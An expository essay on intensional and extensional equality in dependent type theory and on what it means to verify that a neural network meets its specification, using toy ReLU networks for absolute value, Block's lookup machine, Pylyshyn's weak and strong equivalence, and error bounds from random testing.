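# Intensional and extensional equality in checking a neural network against its specification

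## Equality of terms and equality of behaviour in type theory

Two descriptions of a function are extensionally equal on a domain when they give the same output for every input in it. They are intensionally equal when they also meet some stricter condition on how they compute or how they are written. The distinction comes from logic, and it matters whenever someone has to judge whether a program, such as a trained neural network, is the one intended. The network is a function whose numerical constants an optimisation procedure has set from data, and its specification is a statement of what it should compute. Someone who reports that the network implements the specification may mean that the outputs agree, or that the network works in the way the specification describes. Evidence that the outputs agree can be far from enough to show that the network works that way.

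In *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, Church (1941) called two functions the same "in extension" when they accept the same arguments and return the same value for each, and used "in intension" when a more severe criterion of sameness is adopted. Church did not say which criterion is the true one, and noted that there are many, varying in severity. A claim of intensional equality is therefore incomplete without its criterion.

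Type theory supplies one very exact criterion. It is a family of formal languages, descended from a 1971 system by the philosopher Per Martin-Löf, for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Proof assistants such as Lean, Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq), which check proofs by machine, are based on these languages. *Principles of Dependent Type Theory* (Angiuli and Gratzer, 2024) uses the treatment of equality to explain why there are so many of them.

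### Terms, types and reduction

A term is an expression of the language, and a type classifies terms by what they compute. The term 3 has type Nat, the type of natural numbers, "hi" has type String, and a function from numbers to numbers has type Nat → Nat. Angiuli and Gratzer liken the type system to a grammar, since the type checker rejects 1 + "hi" much as a parser rejects mismatched parentheses. The term λn. t is the function that takes n and returns t, where t is a term that may contain n.

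Terms compute by reduction, the replacement of one expression by another according to fixed rules. The basic rule concerns functions: λn. t applied to an argument a reduces to t with a in place of n. Each kind of data then adds rules of its own. Natural numbers start from 0 and grow by a successor operation succ, so that 2 is short for succ (succ 0). A definition of addition by recursion has one rule for each way of building a number, and its author has to choose which of the two arguments to recurse on. Lean's designers chose the second:

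```
n + 0       ⇒  n
n + succ m  ⇒  succ (n + m)
```

With these rules 2 + 2 reduces to 4 in three steps:

```
2 + succ (succ 0)  ⇒  succ (2 + succ 0)
                   ⇒  succ (succ (2 + 0))
                   ⇒  succ (succ 2)
```

The term left when no rule applies any more is the normal form. Two terms are definitionally equal when the theory's fixed computation rules turn both into the same term. (Many authors write "judgmentally equal" for the same relation, and most theories add a rule that identifies a function f with λx. f x.)

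A language needs such a relation built in because types can contain terms. For example, Vec Nat n is the type of lists of exactly n numbers, and appending a list of length n to a list of length m gives a list of type Vec Nat (n + m). Appending two one-element lists gives a list of type Vec Nat (1 + 1), but a function that takes a two-element list has input type Vec Nat 2. The checker has to treat these as one type, and it does so by reducing 1 + 1 to 2. It therefore runs programs while it checks types. It also has to run them on terms with free variables, since the body of a function mentions inputs that have not been supplied yet. Ordinary evaluation works only on closed terms, which have no free variables. Angiuli and Gratzer describe definitional equality as a symbolic evaluation that extends to open terms, in which a rule applies to an open term whenever it would apply no matter what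 the variable stood for.

### Why n + 0 reduces and 0 + n does not

Let n be a variable of type Nat. The term n + 0 matches the first rule for addition whatever n is, and reduces to n. The term 0 + n matches neither rule. The first applies only if n is 0 and the second only if n is a successor, but n is a variable. So 0 + n is already in normal form, and because n is a different normal form, the two are not definitionally equal.

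Imperial College London's *Equality*, a course page on Lean, uses n + 0 and 0 + n to warn mathematicians that definitional equality depends on implementation details. If Lean's designers had defined addition by recursion on the first argument, 0 + n would reduce to n, but n + 0 would not. For real numbers, which Lean constructs from Cauchy sequences, neither r + 0 nor 0 + r is definitionally equal to r.

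Of course 0 + n does equal n, for every n. To express this the theory has a second equality. For any terms a and b of the same type there is a further type, written a = b, whose terms are proofs that a equals b. The terms a and b are propositionally equal when someone supplies such a proof. The basic proof is refl (for reflexivity), of type a = a. Since the checker works up to definitional equality, it also accepts refl as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 and of n + 0 = n. It rejects refl as a proof of 0 + n = n, which needs induction:

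- If n is 0, the left side is 0 + 0. The first rule reduces it to 0, and refl proves 0 = 0.
- If n is succ k, assume a proof of 0 + k = k. The second rule reduces 0 + succ k to succ (0 + k). Applying succ to both sides of the assumed equation gives succ (0 + k) = succ k, which is the equation wanted.

The two cases make up a recursive program that takes a number n and returns a proof of 0 + n = n.

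The type checker does not accept a list of type Vec Nat (0 + n) where the context requires Vec Nat n, but a proof that 0 + n equals n allows a cast. An operation usually called subst or transport takes the list and the proof and returns a list of the right type. This cast cannot fail at run time, because it type-checks only with a machine-checked proof. When n is a particular number, the proof reduces to refl, and the cast then reduces away.

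### Function extensionality

Now compare whole functions, λn. 0 + n and λn. n. The induction shows that they agree on every input, so they are extensionally equal on Nat. They are not definitionally equal, since their normal forms differ. That leaves the question whether they are propositionally equal: does the type (λn. 0 + n) = (λn. n) contain a proof? The principle that would supply one is function extensionality, according to which functions that agree on every input are equal as functions:

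```
(for every x, f x = g x)  →  f = g
```

Function extensionality has no proof in intensional type theory, the version that most proof assistants build on. In *Equality without axioms*, a thread on a discussion board for Lean users, Olšák (2026) asked whether two definitions must be definitionally equal once somebody has proved them equal without axioms. The first reply was yes for closed terms of plain intensional type theory, with λn. n and λn. 0 + n as a counterexample once function extensionality is added. The answer is yes in the plain theory because a closed proof of an equality reduces to refl, there being no other way to build one, and refl proves a = b only where a and b are definitionally equal. If function extensionality had a closed proof, combining it with the induction above would give a closed proof that λn. 0 + n equals λn. n. These would then have to be definitionally equal,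 which they are not.

Intensional type theory cannot refute function extensionality either, because a stronger, consistent theory proves it. Angiuli and Gratzer regard its absence as perhaps the greatest failing of intensional type theory. In their example, mergeSort and bubbleSort return the same sorted list on every input, but nobody can prove within the theory that they are equal as functions. Suppose an engineer replaces every call to bubbleSort in a larger program with a call to mergeSort. With function extensionality, the old and new versions are immediately provably equal. Without it, someone has to go through the program's text and argue that each part respects the replacement, even though it is impossible to write a part that does not.

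Users of intensional theories commonly add function extensionality as an axiom, but some closed terms then no longer reduce to a value. For example, the axiom gives a proof that λn. 0 + n equals λn. n, and this proof can be used to cast the boolean true from Bool to Bool. The cast would reduce to true if the proof reduced to refl, but an axiom has no computation rule, so both the proof and the cast are stuck. The result is a closed boolean that reduces to neither true nor false, although one can still prove that it equals true.

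### The reflection rule

One could avoid these complications by merging the two equalities with the reflection rule, which lets one conclude from any proof of a = b that a and b are definitionally equal. A type theory with this rule is called extensional. Winterhalter, Sozeau and Tabareau (2018), in *Eliminating Reflection from Type Theory*, derive function extensionality from the rule as follows.

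1. Assume a proof that f x = g x for every x.
2. Take x as a variable. By reflection, f x and g x are definitionally equal.
3. Definitional equality carries over to larger terms, so λx. f x and λx. g x are definitionally equal.
4. These are definitionally equal to f and g, so refl proves f = g.

Under reflection, 0 + n and n are interchangeable everywhere, as they are in ordinary mathematics, but type checking becomes harder. Consider a function, also from Winterhalter and colleagues, that takes two types A and B, a proof e that A = B, and a term x of type A, and returns x as a term of type B. With reflection this is correct, since e makes A and B definitionally equal. However, the body of the function is just x and does not mention e, so a checker given only the term has to find the proof again. In this example the proof is among the inputs, but in general no algorithm can find it.

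Castellan, Clairambault and Dybjer (2015), in *Undecidability of Equality in the Free Locally Cartesian Closed Category (Extended version)*, have a compact proof of this. It relies on combinatory logic, a tiny programming language with two constants k and s, an operation of application, and two equations:

```
k x y    =  x
s x y z  =  x z (y z)
```

Combinatory logic can express any computation, and no algorithm decides whether its two equations convert one program into another. In extensional type theory, we can assume variables for a base type, its elements k and s, an application operation on it, and proofs of the two equations. Reflection turns the assumed equations into definitional equalities. Two combinatory programs M and M′ are then definitionally equal under these assumptions exactly when the equations convert one into the other. Convertible programs are clearly definitionally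 equal. The converse holds because we can interpret the base type as the set of combinatory programs up to convertibility, and every equality the theory derives must hold in that interpretation. A decision procedure for definitional equality would therefore decide convertibility, which is impossible. Type checking is undecidable too, because refl has type M = M′ exactly when M and M′ are definitionally equal.

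An older proof, from Hofmann's 1995 doctoral thesis *Extensional concepts in intensional type theory* and retold by Angiuli and Gratzer, uses only closed programs and assumes no equations. For a Turing machine M, let run M be the function that takes a number t and returns true if M, started on its own code, halts with result 1 in fewer than t steps, and false otherwise. The proof compares run M with the function that always returns false. If M halts with result 0, we can prove that run M always returns false by checking finitely many values of t and giving one general argument for all larger values. By reflection, the two functions are then definitionally equal. If M halts with result 1, the functions differ at some t, so a consistent theory cannot equate them. An algorithm for definitional equality would therefore give an answer for every machine and separate those that halt with 0 from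 those that halt with 1. A classical theorem of computability shows that no algorithm can do this.

A rule weaker than full reflection would also identify 0 + n with n. It makes two functions on numbers definitionally equal whenever they agree at 0 and obey the same recursion from there on. Angiuli and Gratzer show, by a variation on the Turing machine argument, that even this rule makes equality undecidable.

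Checking is easier without rules of this kind. In *Decidability of Conversion for Type Theory in Type Theory*, Abel, Öhman and Vezzosi give a practical algorithm for comparing terms in an intensional theory with functions, natural numbers and a universe (a type whose elements are types), and prove it correct in Agda. In such a theory an algorithm can decide whether a given term proves a given statement, but whether a statement has any proof at all is undecidable with or without reflection, as Castellan and colleagues show by the same encoding of combinatory logic. The user of an intensional theory, rather than the checker, has to find the equality proofs and write them into the term. Systems with the reflection rule, such as Nuprl and Andromeda, instead check derivations, which record the steps that a bare term omits.

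In practice, proof checkers also implement definitional equality imperfectly. Lean's test for it is not transitive, although the relation is transitive as theorists define it. One contributor to Olšák's thread gave three functions for which Lean accepts refl as a proof that the first equals the second and that the second equals the third, but not that the first equals the third.

In type theory, "extensional" and "intensional" describe the behaviour of definitional equality, according to *extensional type theory*, a page on nLab, a wiki on category theory and logic. If a theory has reflection, definitional equality coincides with propositional equality, and the theory counts as extensional. Without reflection, definitional equality can be finer, and the theory counts as intensional. Some writers call a theory extensional because it has function extensionality, but adding function extensionality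 as an axiom to an intensional theory leaves it intensional. According to nLab, function extensionality can also fail in an extensional theory, though the four-step derivation above rules this out if the theory has the rule that identifies f with λx. f x. Two functions are extensionally equal if they agree on every input, a definition that does not require choosing a type theory.

### Hofmann's conservativity result

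Reflection makes checking undecidable, and Hofmann's thesis shows that dropping it loses almost no theorems about behaviour. Intensional type theory lacks two principles that reflection provides, function extensionality and uniqueness of identity proofs. The second states that any two proofs of the same equality are themselves equal. The thesis also settled an open question by showing that intensional type theory does not prove the uniqueness principle, since there are models in which an element has several distinct proofs of equality with itself.

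Let A be any statement that can already be formulated in intensional type theory. By the conservativity theorem, if extensional type theory proves A, then intensional type theory with function extensionality and uniqueness of identity proofs also proves A. The restriction on A is necessary, since some statements are well typed only because of the reflection rule.

Hofmann treated propositionally equal terms of the intensional theory as identical, which produces a model of the extensional theory. Winterhalter and colleagues point out that it is not clear how to extract an explicit procedure for converting proofs from this. They built one and verified it in Coq. It takes a derivation that uses reflection and returns an ordinary intensional term in which every use of the rule has become an explicit cast. The function that returned x at type B now returns x with a cast along e. If the original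 statement made sense in the intensional theory, the translation returns the same statement, up to definitional equality. A single extensional term can have several translations, depending on which derivation one starts from. They differ only in where the casts are, but the proof has to establish that they are always propositionally equal, which is laborious.

Kapulkin and Li (2023), in *Extensional concepts in intensional type theory, revisited*, strengthen the result. Conservativity concerns only which statements have proofs, whereas they prove a Morita equivalence, which also compares the types and terms of the two theories. Roughly, every type on the extensional side is equivalent to the translation of a type on the intensional side, and every term of a translated type is propositionally equal to the translation of an intensional term. They observe that Hofmann's proof already showed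 more than his theorem stated, because the language for stating the stronger result did not yet exist. Bocquet (2020), in *Coherence of strict equalities in dependent type theories*, reconstructs the proof in a different way and extends the method to theories without uniqueness of identity proofs.

*Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) describes a practical use of this idea in translating Lean's proofs into Dedukti, another formal system. In the first step, a tool called Lean4Less removes three computation rules from Lean, one of which makes any two proofs of the same proposition definitionally equal. Wherever a proof relied on these rules, the tool inserts casts along provable equalities, so the theorems can still be proved.

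So the line between definitional and propositional equality is largely an engineering choice. A theory's designers can move an equation from one side to the other without changing what users can prove, though this makes the theory less convenient to use or slows checking. To establish that two programs behave alike on every input, it is enough to prove that their outputs are propositionally equal at each input, and definitional equality of the programs would add nothing to that conclusion.

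### Same result, same algorithm, same test

Definitionally equal programs need not run the same algorithm, because definitional equality ignores the steps of reduction. The terms 2 + 2 and 4 are definitionally equal, although the first takes three steps to reduce and the second takes none. Similarly, mergeSort and bubbleSort applied to the list 3, 1, 2 both reduce to 1, 2, 3, so the two applied terms are definitionally equal even though the programs do different work. When applied to a variable list, both programs get stuck, because their next step depends on whether the list is empty. The stuck terms differ, so the two functions are not definitionally equal.

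That difference doesn't measure how the algorithms differ either. The functions λn. n + 0 and λn. n are definitionally equal, although the first performs an addition and the second does not. If Lean defined addition by recursion on the other argument, the two functions would not be definitionally equal, though their behaviour would be the same. Angiuli and Gratzer add that although mergeSort and bubbleSort cannot be proved equal in intensional type theory, they cannot be proved different either, because the theory does not represent running time. Studying running time inside the theory would require further axioms, and probably giving up the basic computation rule for functions as an equality. If a function applied to an argument is equal to its result, no operation that respects equality can count the step between them. "Same algorithm" is another of Church's degrees of intensionality, and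 it needs its own definition.

A passed test on a concrete input is a definitional equality, the strictest relation in the theory apart from literal identity of symbols. For example, applying λn. 0 + n and λn. n to the number 7 gives two closed terms that both reduce to 7. Testing falls short of proof in the inputs it covers, not in the strength of the equality it establishes. A thousand passed tests are a thousand definitional equalities between closed terms, but none of them covers the next input. For 0 + n, the induction extended the equality to all inputs by getting from an arbitrary k to succ k.

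Passing every possible test would not guarantee that a proof exists either. Take the function run M again, with a machine M that never halts with result 1. For each number t, run M t reduces to false, so the function agrees everywhere with the one that always returns false. If the theory had a proof of every such agreement, one could decide whether an arbitrary machine ever halts with result 1 by running the machine and searching for a proof of agreement in parallel until one of them succeeded. No algorithm can decide this. So, provided the theory proves nothing false, for some machines the two functions are extensionally equal but the theory contains no proof of it. The argument depends on t ranging over infinitely many numbers. A network whose inputs have fixed size and finite precision has only finitely many possible inputs, so a proof could in principle go through them one at a time,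 though this usually takes too much computation to be practical.

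## What a specification can ask of a network

Anyone checking a network first has to decide which claim to check. The claim may be only that the network gave the right outputs on the inputs someone tried, that it gives the right output on every input in a stated domain, or that it arrives at its outputs in a particular way.

### Four networks and one specification

The specification is the absolute value function on the integers, |x|, which returns x when x is at least 0 and −x otherwise. The networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

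```
A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
B(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x)
C(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x
D(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1000)
```

Network A computes the absolute value of x with one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. On −3 the units give 0 and 3, which add up to 3. B is A with its units swapped. C has a single unit and a skip connection, which carries the input straight to the output. On 5 it computes 10 − 5, and on −3 it computes 0 + 3. D is A with a third unit that subtracts the excess when x is above 1000. D(1001) is therefore 1001 − 1, and D returns 1000 for every input from 1000 up. D is correct on all negative inputs.

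If a tester tries all 201 integers from −100 to 100, the four networks pass every test. This is called sampled agreement, which means equal outputs on the inputs that the tester tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through its input–output pairs on a finite test set, so the direct evidence from such work is sampled agreement.

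Extensional equality on a domain is a stronger claim, and whether it holds depends on the domain. All four networks are extensionally equal to |x| from −1000 to 1000, but only A, B and C are on all the integers, so "D is correct" is neither true nor false without a stated domain.

A stricter specification requires the network to compute the positive part of x and the negative part of x separately, add them, and do nothing else. A and B meet it. C does not, because nothing in C holds the negative part. D does not either, because it does something further after computing both parts.

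| Claim | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the tests from −100 to 100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Right on every integer from −1000 to 1000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Right on every integer | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Only adds the positive and negative parts | yes | yes | no | no |

### Requirements that mention only inputs and outputs

An input-output specification concerns only inputs and outputs, so two networks that agree on every input in the domain either both meet it or both fail it. "Equal to |x| on every integer" is one example, but a specification of this kind need not determine the whole function. All four networks meet the requirement never to return a negative number. A, B and C also meet the requirement to give the same output for x and −x, but D fails it, since D(−1001) is 1001 and D(1001) is 1000.

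Partial requirements like these are often the best that anyone can write. Arbital's *Intension vs. extension* describes a network that separates cat photos from other photos. Its extension is the set of photos it accepts, which almost certainly includes some that people would not call cat photos and omits some that they would. Nobody has a formula like |x| for "cat photo", but one can still require, for instance, that a slight change in brightness never changes the network's answer.

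A full specification can be derived from conditions that the task imposes. David Marr, who studied vision, held that an information-processing machine has to be understood at three levels. At the first, a theorist states what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Marr's example was a cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not change if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition, so a cash register should add. Two conditions define |x| in the same way. The output equals x when x is at least 0, and x and −x give the same output. An input-output specification records what the machine should compute but not why, so if the reasons behind it are mistaken, a network can match it on every input and still be wrong for the job.

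A checker might demand that the network N be definitionally equal to its specification S, meaning that fixed computation rules reduce both to the same term. This would be enough, because if N and S reduce to the same term, then so do N applied to 7 and S applied to 7, and likewise for every other input.

It is not necessary, however. If A is the written specification and B is the network, neither ReLU(x) nor ReLU(−x) can reduce to a number, because x is a variable, and under the usual definitions of integer arithmetic the two normal forms keep their summands in different orders. The order makes no difference, but that is a theorem about addition that has to be proved, not a computation rule. B therefore fails, although it differs from A only in the order of its units. C fails too, because the equation 2·ReLU(x) − x = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) needs a proof by cases, for x ≥ 0 and x < 0. The demand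 would reject two of the three correct networks. It does not make sense for a partial specification such as "never returns a negative number", which is not a term that a network could be compared to.

Definitional equality is sufficient proof that a network meets an input-output specification, but its absence doesn't show whether the outputs are correct.

### Requirements on the computation

An algorithmic specification constrains how a network computes its output, so two extensionally equal networks can differ in whether they meet it. Only one of A and C computes the negative part of x. A proof that C returns |x| on every integer would not show whether C computes the negative part, so extensional equality does not establish that a network meets an algorithmic specification.

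If the requirement is stated as a property of functions from integers to integers, nobody can prove within type theory that it holds of A and fails of C, since the two agree on every input, as mergeSort and bubbleSort do. The requirement has to be about the network's description, which is a list of its units, weights and connections. A separate procedure takes this list and an input and returns the output. A and C have different lists, so a property of lists, such as "has two units", can hold of one and fail of the other.

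This puts algorithmic specifications at Marr's second level, which covers how a machine represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. A cash register, for example, may use Arabic numerals and add the least significant digits first, carrying as it goes. The third level is the physical device. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure as the register's wiring. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the levels to neural networks. Researchers already know essentially everything that can be stated formally about the lowest level, which consists of matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, but they don't know the procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful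 to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's. "Add the positive and negative parts" is behaviourally faithful to C but not explanatorily faithful. Their definition also refers to a particular distribution of inputs, so a claim about the procedure needs a stated domain, just as a claim about outputs does.

The procedure can matter because a rule may forbid the use of some variable. For example, a network with a forbidden second input z might compute A(x) + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z), which equals |x| for every z. This network satisfies a rule that the output must not depend on z, but it breaks a rule that z must play no part in the computation, even though its outputs are the same as those of a network without z.

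Real cases are harder, because the variable usually enters through a proxy, as when a postcode reveals a person's ethnic origin. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) develops a definition of proxy use. It splits a program into one part that computes an intermediate value and another that has a variable in that value's place, so that substituting the first part for the variable gives back the program. If any split with the right outputs counts, the proxy's effect can cancel out. The paper proves that no definition of proxy use can satisfy four natural properties stated in terms of what the functions compute. It therefore uses a syntactic definition, in which the split has to follow the program as written, and gives an algorithm for detecting such splits, so proxy use can still be checked.

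Another reason is that a network may contain a dormant mechanism. D meets its input-output specification on the domain from −1000 to 1000, but its third unit never does anything there. An engineer who doubts that inputs will stay within that domain could reasonably reject D and ask for a network without the unit.

Engineers also want to change networks. Suppose a user wants the output to be x for x at least 0 and −3x otherwise. In A, the engineer only has to change the weight on the second unit from 1 to 3. In C, the obvious edit is to change the weight on the skip connection from −1 to −3. This gives the right answer on negative inputs, but on 5 the network now returns 10 − 15, which is −5. The engineer also has to raise the other weight from 2 to 4. Comparing the outputs of A and C before the edit could not have revealed this difference.

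*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that trained networks have this trouble on a much larger scale. Under this hypothesis, a network has several mechanisms for the same function where it would ideally reuse one representation of a concept. These mechanisms become entangled with others, so that behaviours that should be independent affect each other. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), contrasts such networks with ones that represent each regularity once and keep independent factors apart. It claims that networks of the second kind resist catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new, but that they are rare among the networks that solve a given problem and most current learning algorithms are unlikely to find them. Somebody who plans to keep training a network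 may therefore have a practical reason to prefer one of two networks whose outputs are the same today.

Definitional equality does not capture these requirements either. The term "if false then 1000 else A(x)" reduces to A(x), so it is definitionally equal to A even though it contains a dormant branch. B adds the positive and negative parts exactly as required but is not definitionally equal to A. Comparing the networks' descriptions instead of their functions would ensure that equal networks meet the same requirements, but it would still reject B, because two explicit lists of weights are definitionally equal only if they reduce to the same list. Such a strict test is appropriate when the claim is that a delivered file is the one an auditor examined, and an ordinary file comparison is enough to check that.

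### Block's lookup machine

The best-known argument that the right outputs may not be enough is about intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. It argued against a refined version of the Turing test, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because the test covers everything an interrogator might type, the argument concerns extensional equality rather than sampled agreement.

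Block's counterexample is a machine that can hold a conversation of up to an hour. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so a large team with many years of funding could in principle list all the strings in which one party's contributions are sensible. The team might judge what is sensible by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types out that string's second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It answers everything sensibly, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of all its clever replies beforehand.

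A network can do the same for |x|. For any integer k, the expression

```
ReLU(x − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(x − k − 1)
```

is 1 when x = k and 0 at every other integer. Multiply it by the stored answer |k| and add up the results for every k from −1000 to 1000, leaving out k = 0, where the answer is 0 anyway. This takes 6,000 units, three for each of 2,000 entries. On the whole domain the outputs are those of A, but the change that took one new weight in A now takes a thousand, one for each negative entry.

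Hanoch Ben-Yami's reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his conclusion about intelligence, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. We can use the example without settling that dispute. If a user asks for a network that works answers out and does not look them up, the 6,000-unit network fails and A passes.

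Block argued that if we met Martians who behaved just as we do but had very different psychological mechanisms, it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent on that ground. His position requires only that at least one kind of processing be ruled out as a source of intelligent behaviour. Algorithmic specifications can have the same form. "No lookup table" excludes one way of computing |x| and leaves A, B and C all acceptable, whereas definitional equality with A would also exclude B and C. A requirement that names the mechanism to be avoided is often closer to what the user worries about than one that prescribes a single correct mechanism.

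### Weak and strong equivalence

A requirement that prescribes a mechanism must define what counts as a step. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn addressed this problem for models of the mind in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of the 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. Two programs are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Strong equivalence makes sense only relative to a functional architecture, the set of operations that the machine performs without further steps. An algorithm runs directly on an architecture if each of its elementary steps matches a basic operation with the same input-output behaviour.

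Strong equivalence is therefore weak equivalence of the parts, because only inputs and outputs count inside a basic operation. If the basic operation is a single unit, A and C differ because A uses two units and C uses one, but if it is a whole network of this size, nothing distinguishes them. Whoever writes an algorithmic specification has to choose what counts as a basic operation. Pylyshyn held that there is no neutral description, because every algorithm presupposes some architecture.

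Pylyshyn had no developed theory of when two algorithms are the same, so he proposed a necessary condition, complexity equivalence, which requires the work in both processes to grow in the same way with the input. A hash table finds an entry in roughly the same number of steps however many entries it holds. If a Turing machine, which stores everything on one long tape, emulates the same procedure, the number of steps grows as the square of the number of strings on the tape, so the two processes fail the condition. The total number of steps does not matter, and one may merge any unbranching sequence of operations that each take a fixed amount of work into a single operation. A loop cannot be merged in this way if its number of repetitions depends on the input.

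The condition helps little with networks like those above. Each performs the same operations on every input, so A, C and the 6,000-unit lookup network all reduce to a single operation, and complexity equivalence treats them as equivalent. The condition can distinguish systems whose number of steps varies with the problem, such as a language model that writes out longer reasoning for harder questions.

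Pylyshyn also had to answer the complaint that psychologists have only behaviour to go on and so can never establish more than weak equivalence. He replied that different kinds of behaviour play different roles in a theory. A model should produce a person's solution to a problem, while the time the person took is evidence of how much processing went on. A model that printed both the solution and the correct time would fit the data perfectly but would still not be an adequate model of the process, because it would have calculated the time as one more answer. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence cannot decide between rival models unless the states the models postulate correspond, type by type, to states of the brain. On that view, mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain.

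The situation is better with artificial networks because researchers can record what happens inside them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that researchers cannot tell apart with any number of behavioural trials of a given kind, but can tell apart by recording from a single internal unit.

### Whether such requirements are about behaviour after all

One might object that requirements on the computation are really requirements on behaviour, and look different only because someone has drawn the domain too narrowly. D seems to support this. The engineer who disliked its third unit was worried about inputs above 1000. If those inputs matter, the specification should include them, and then D fails on its output at 1001, with no need to mention dormant mechanisms. The lookup network also fails there, since it returns 0. Block's machine has no replies after an hour.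 Block replied, correctly, that programmers could prepare a machine for a test of any given length, but each such machine still fails a longer test.

An example in Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) also shows how much a wider domain can reveal. A box emits electrical pulses. Normally a double pulse comes before a single one, but after two long-short pairs the order is reversed. A model that reproduces this pattern would be easy to build but would reveal almost nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where a double pulse is the letter i, a single pulse is e and the two long-short pairs are c. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German instead, the pattern disappears, with no change in the wiring. An observer who had heard only English would have wrongly attributed the pattern to the box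 itself.

The objection succeeds when the worry is about inputs the network may one day receive, and the right response is then to state a larger domain. It does not succeed in general. If we add the unit ReLU(−1 − ReLU(x)) to A, the sum inside the unit is never above −1, because ReLU(x) is never negative. The unit therefore outputs 0 on every integer, so no larger set of integers will expose it. C also remains as awkward to edit as before, though its outputs are right everywhere.

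The objector can reply by including interventions, in which an experimenter sets a value inside the network. If the experimenter gives A the input 5 and forces its second unit to output 10, A outputs 15. With the second unit forced to h, A computes ReLU(x) + h, a function of two arguments. The requirement that the negative part be a separate, additive component then becomes an ordinary claim about that function's outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ under intervention.

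This answer is a good account of what many algorithmic requirements mean, but it doesn't support checking only the original outputs, because these do not determine what will happen under intervention. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes a toy system with two binary internal variables, x and y, of which only x is visible as output. One machine keeps both variables in registers and updates them as inputs arrive. Another stores the output that the system would give for every possible history of inputs. The two machines give the same outputs, but an experimenter can change y in the first and watch the later outputs, while the second has no y to change. Even stating this intervention requires looking inside the machine and deciding which component is supposed to be y. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), a lookup table likewise fails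 a test of internal organisation although its outputs are right.

Block had already allowed the behaviourist some reference to internal states. Block defined a capacity as a set of conditionals of the form "if the system is in state s and receives input i, it emits o", so a paralysed person can keep the capacity to answer sensibly. Block held that this concession would not save behaviourism, because the lookup machine has the capacity too. That seems right for the states Block had in mind, such as working organs, suitable motives or intact fuses. But interventions on the intermediate steps could distinguish the machine from a person, because altering one stored sentence affects only the conversations that reach it, whereas altering one of a person's beliefs would affect what they say in a great many.

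Some requirements are not behavioural even if interventions on units count as behaviour. Suppose a network stores a customer's telephone number as a constant inside a unit, and the weight from that unit to the output is 0. No input reveals the number, and forcing the unit to any value leaves the output unchanged. The network still breaks a rule against storing the number. The objector could count changes to the weights as interventions too, since raising the weight from 0 would make the number show up in the outputs. But then "behaviour" would include every fact about the network's description, and calling a requirement behavioural would no longer rule anything out.

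## What agreement on test inputs establishes

Passing 10,000 tests does not prove that a network is correct on any other input. If the test inputs were chosen at random, however, a network with many wrong outputs would probably have failed at least one test. The results therefore put an upper limit on how often the network is wrong, though no number of random tests brings that limit down to zero.

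### How many errors a clean run allows

Let p be the network's error rate, the probability that its output is wrong on a randomly drawn input. The network passes one test with probability 1 − p, and if the draws are independent it passes all of n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. With the usual threshold of 5%, the largest error rate still compatible with a clean run satisfies

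```
(1 − p)^n      =  0.05
n · ln(1 − p)  =  ln 0.05  ≈  −3
p              ≈  3/n
```

where the last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n clean tests, then, p is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

A network that reads four symbols from an alphabet of 64 has 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. If it gives the right output on 10,000 uniformly drawn inputs, the error rate p is at most about 0.03%, which still allows wrong outputs on about 5,000 inputs. A network that gives wrong outputs on 1,000 inputs would pass all 10,000 tests more than half the time, and one that fails on a single input would pass 99.94% of the time.

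The 95% describes the test procedure, which produces a clean run less than 5% of the time if the true error rate is above the limit. The 95% is not the probability that this network has fewer than 5,000 wrong inputs, because that also depends on how common good networks were before testing.

Further tests lower the limit, but they are an inefficient way to establish extensional equality. To rule out even one wrong input at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 50 million random draws, three times the size of the domain, because some draws repeat earlier ones. A tester who avoids repeats still has to cover 95% of the domain, so it is better to test the remaining 5% as well and have a proof.

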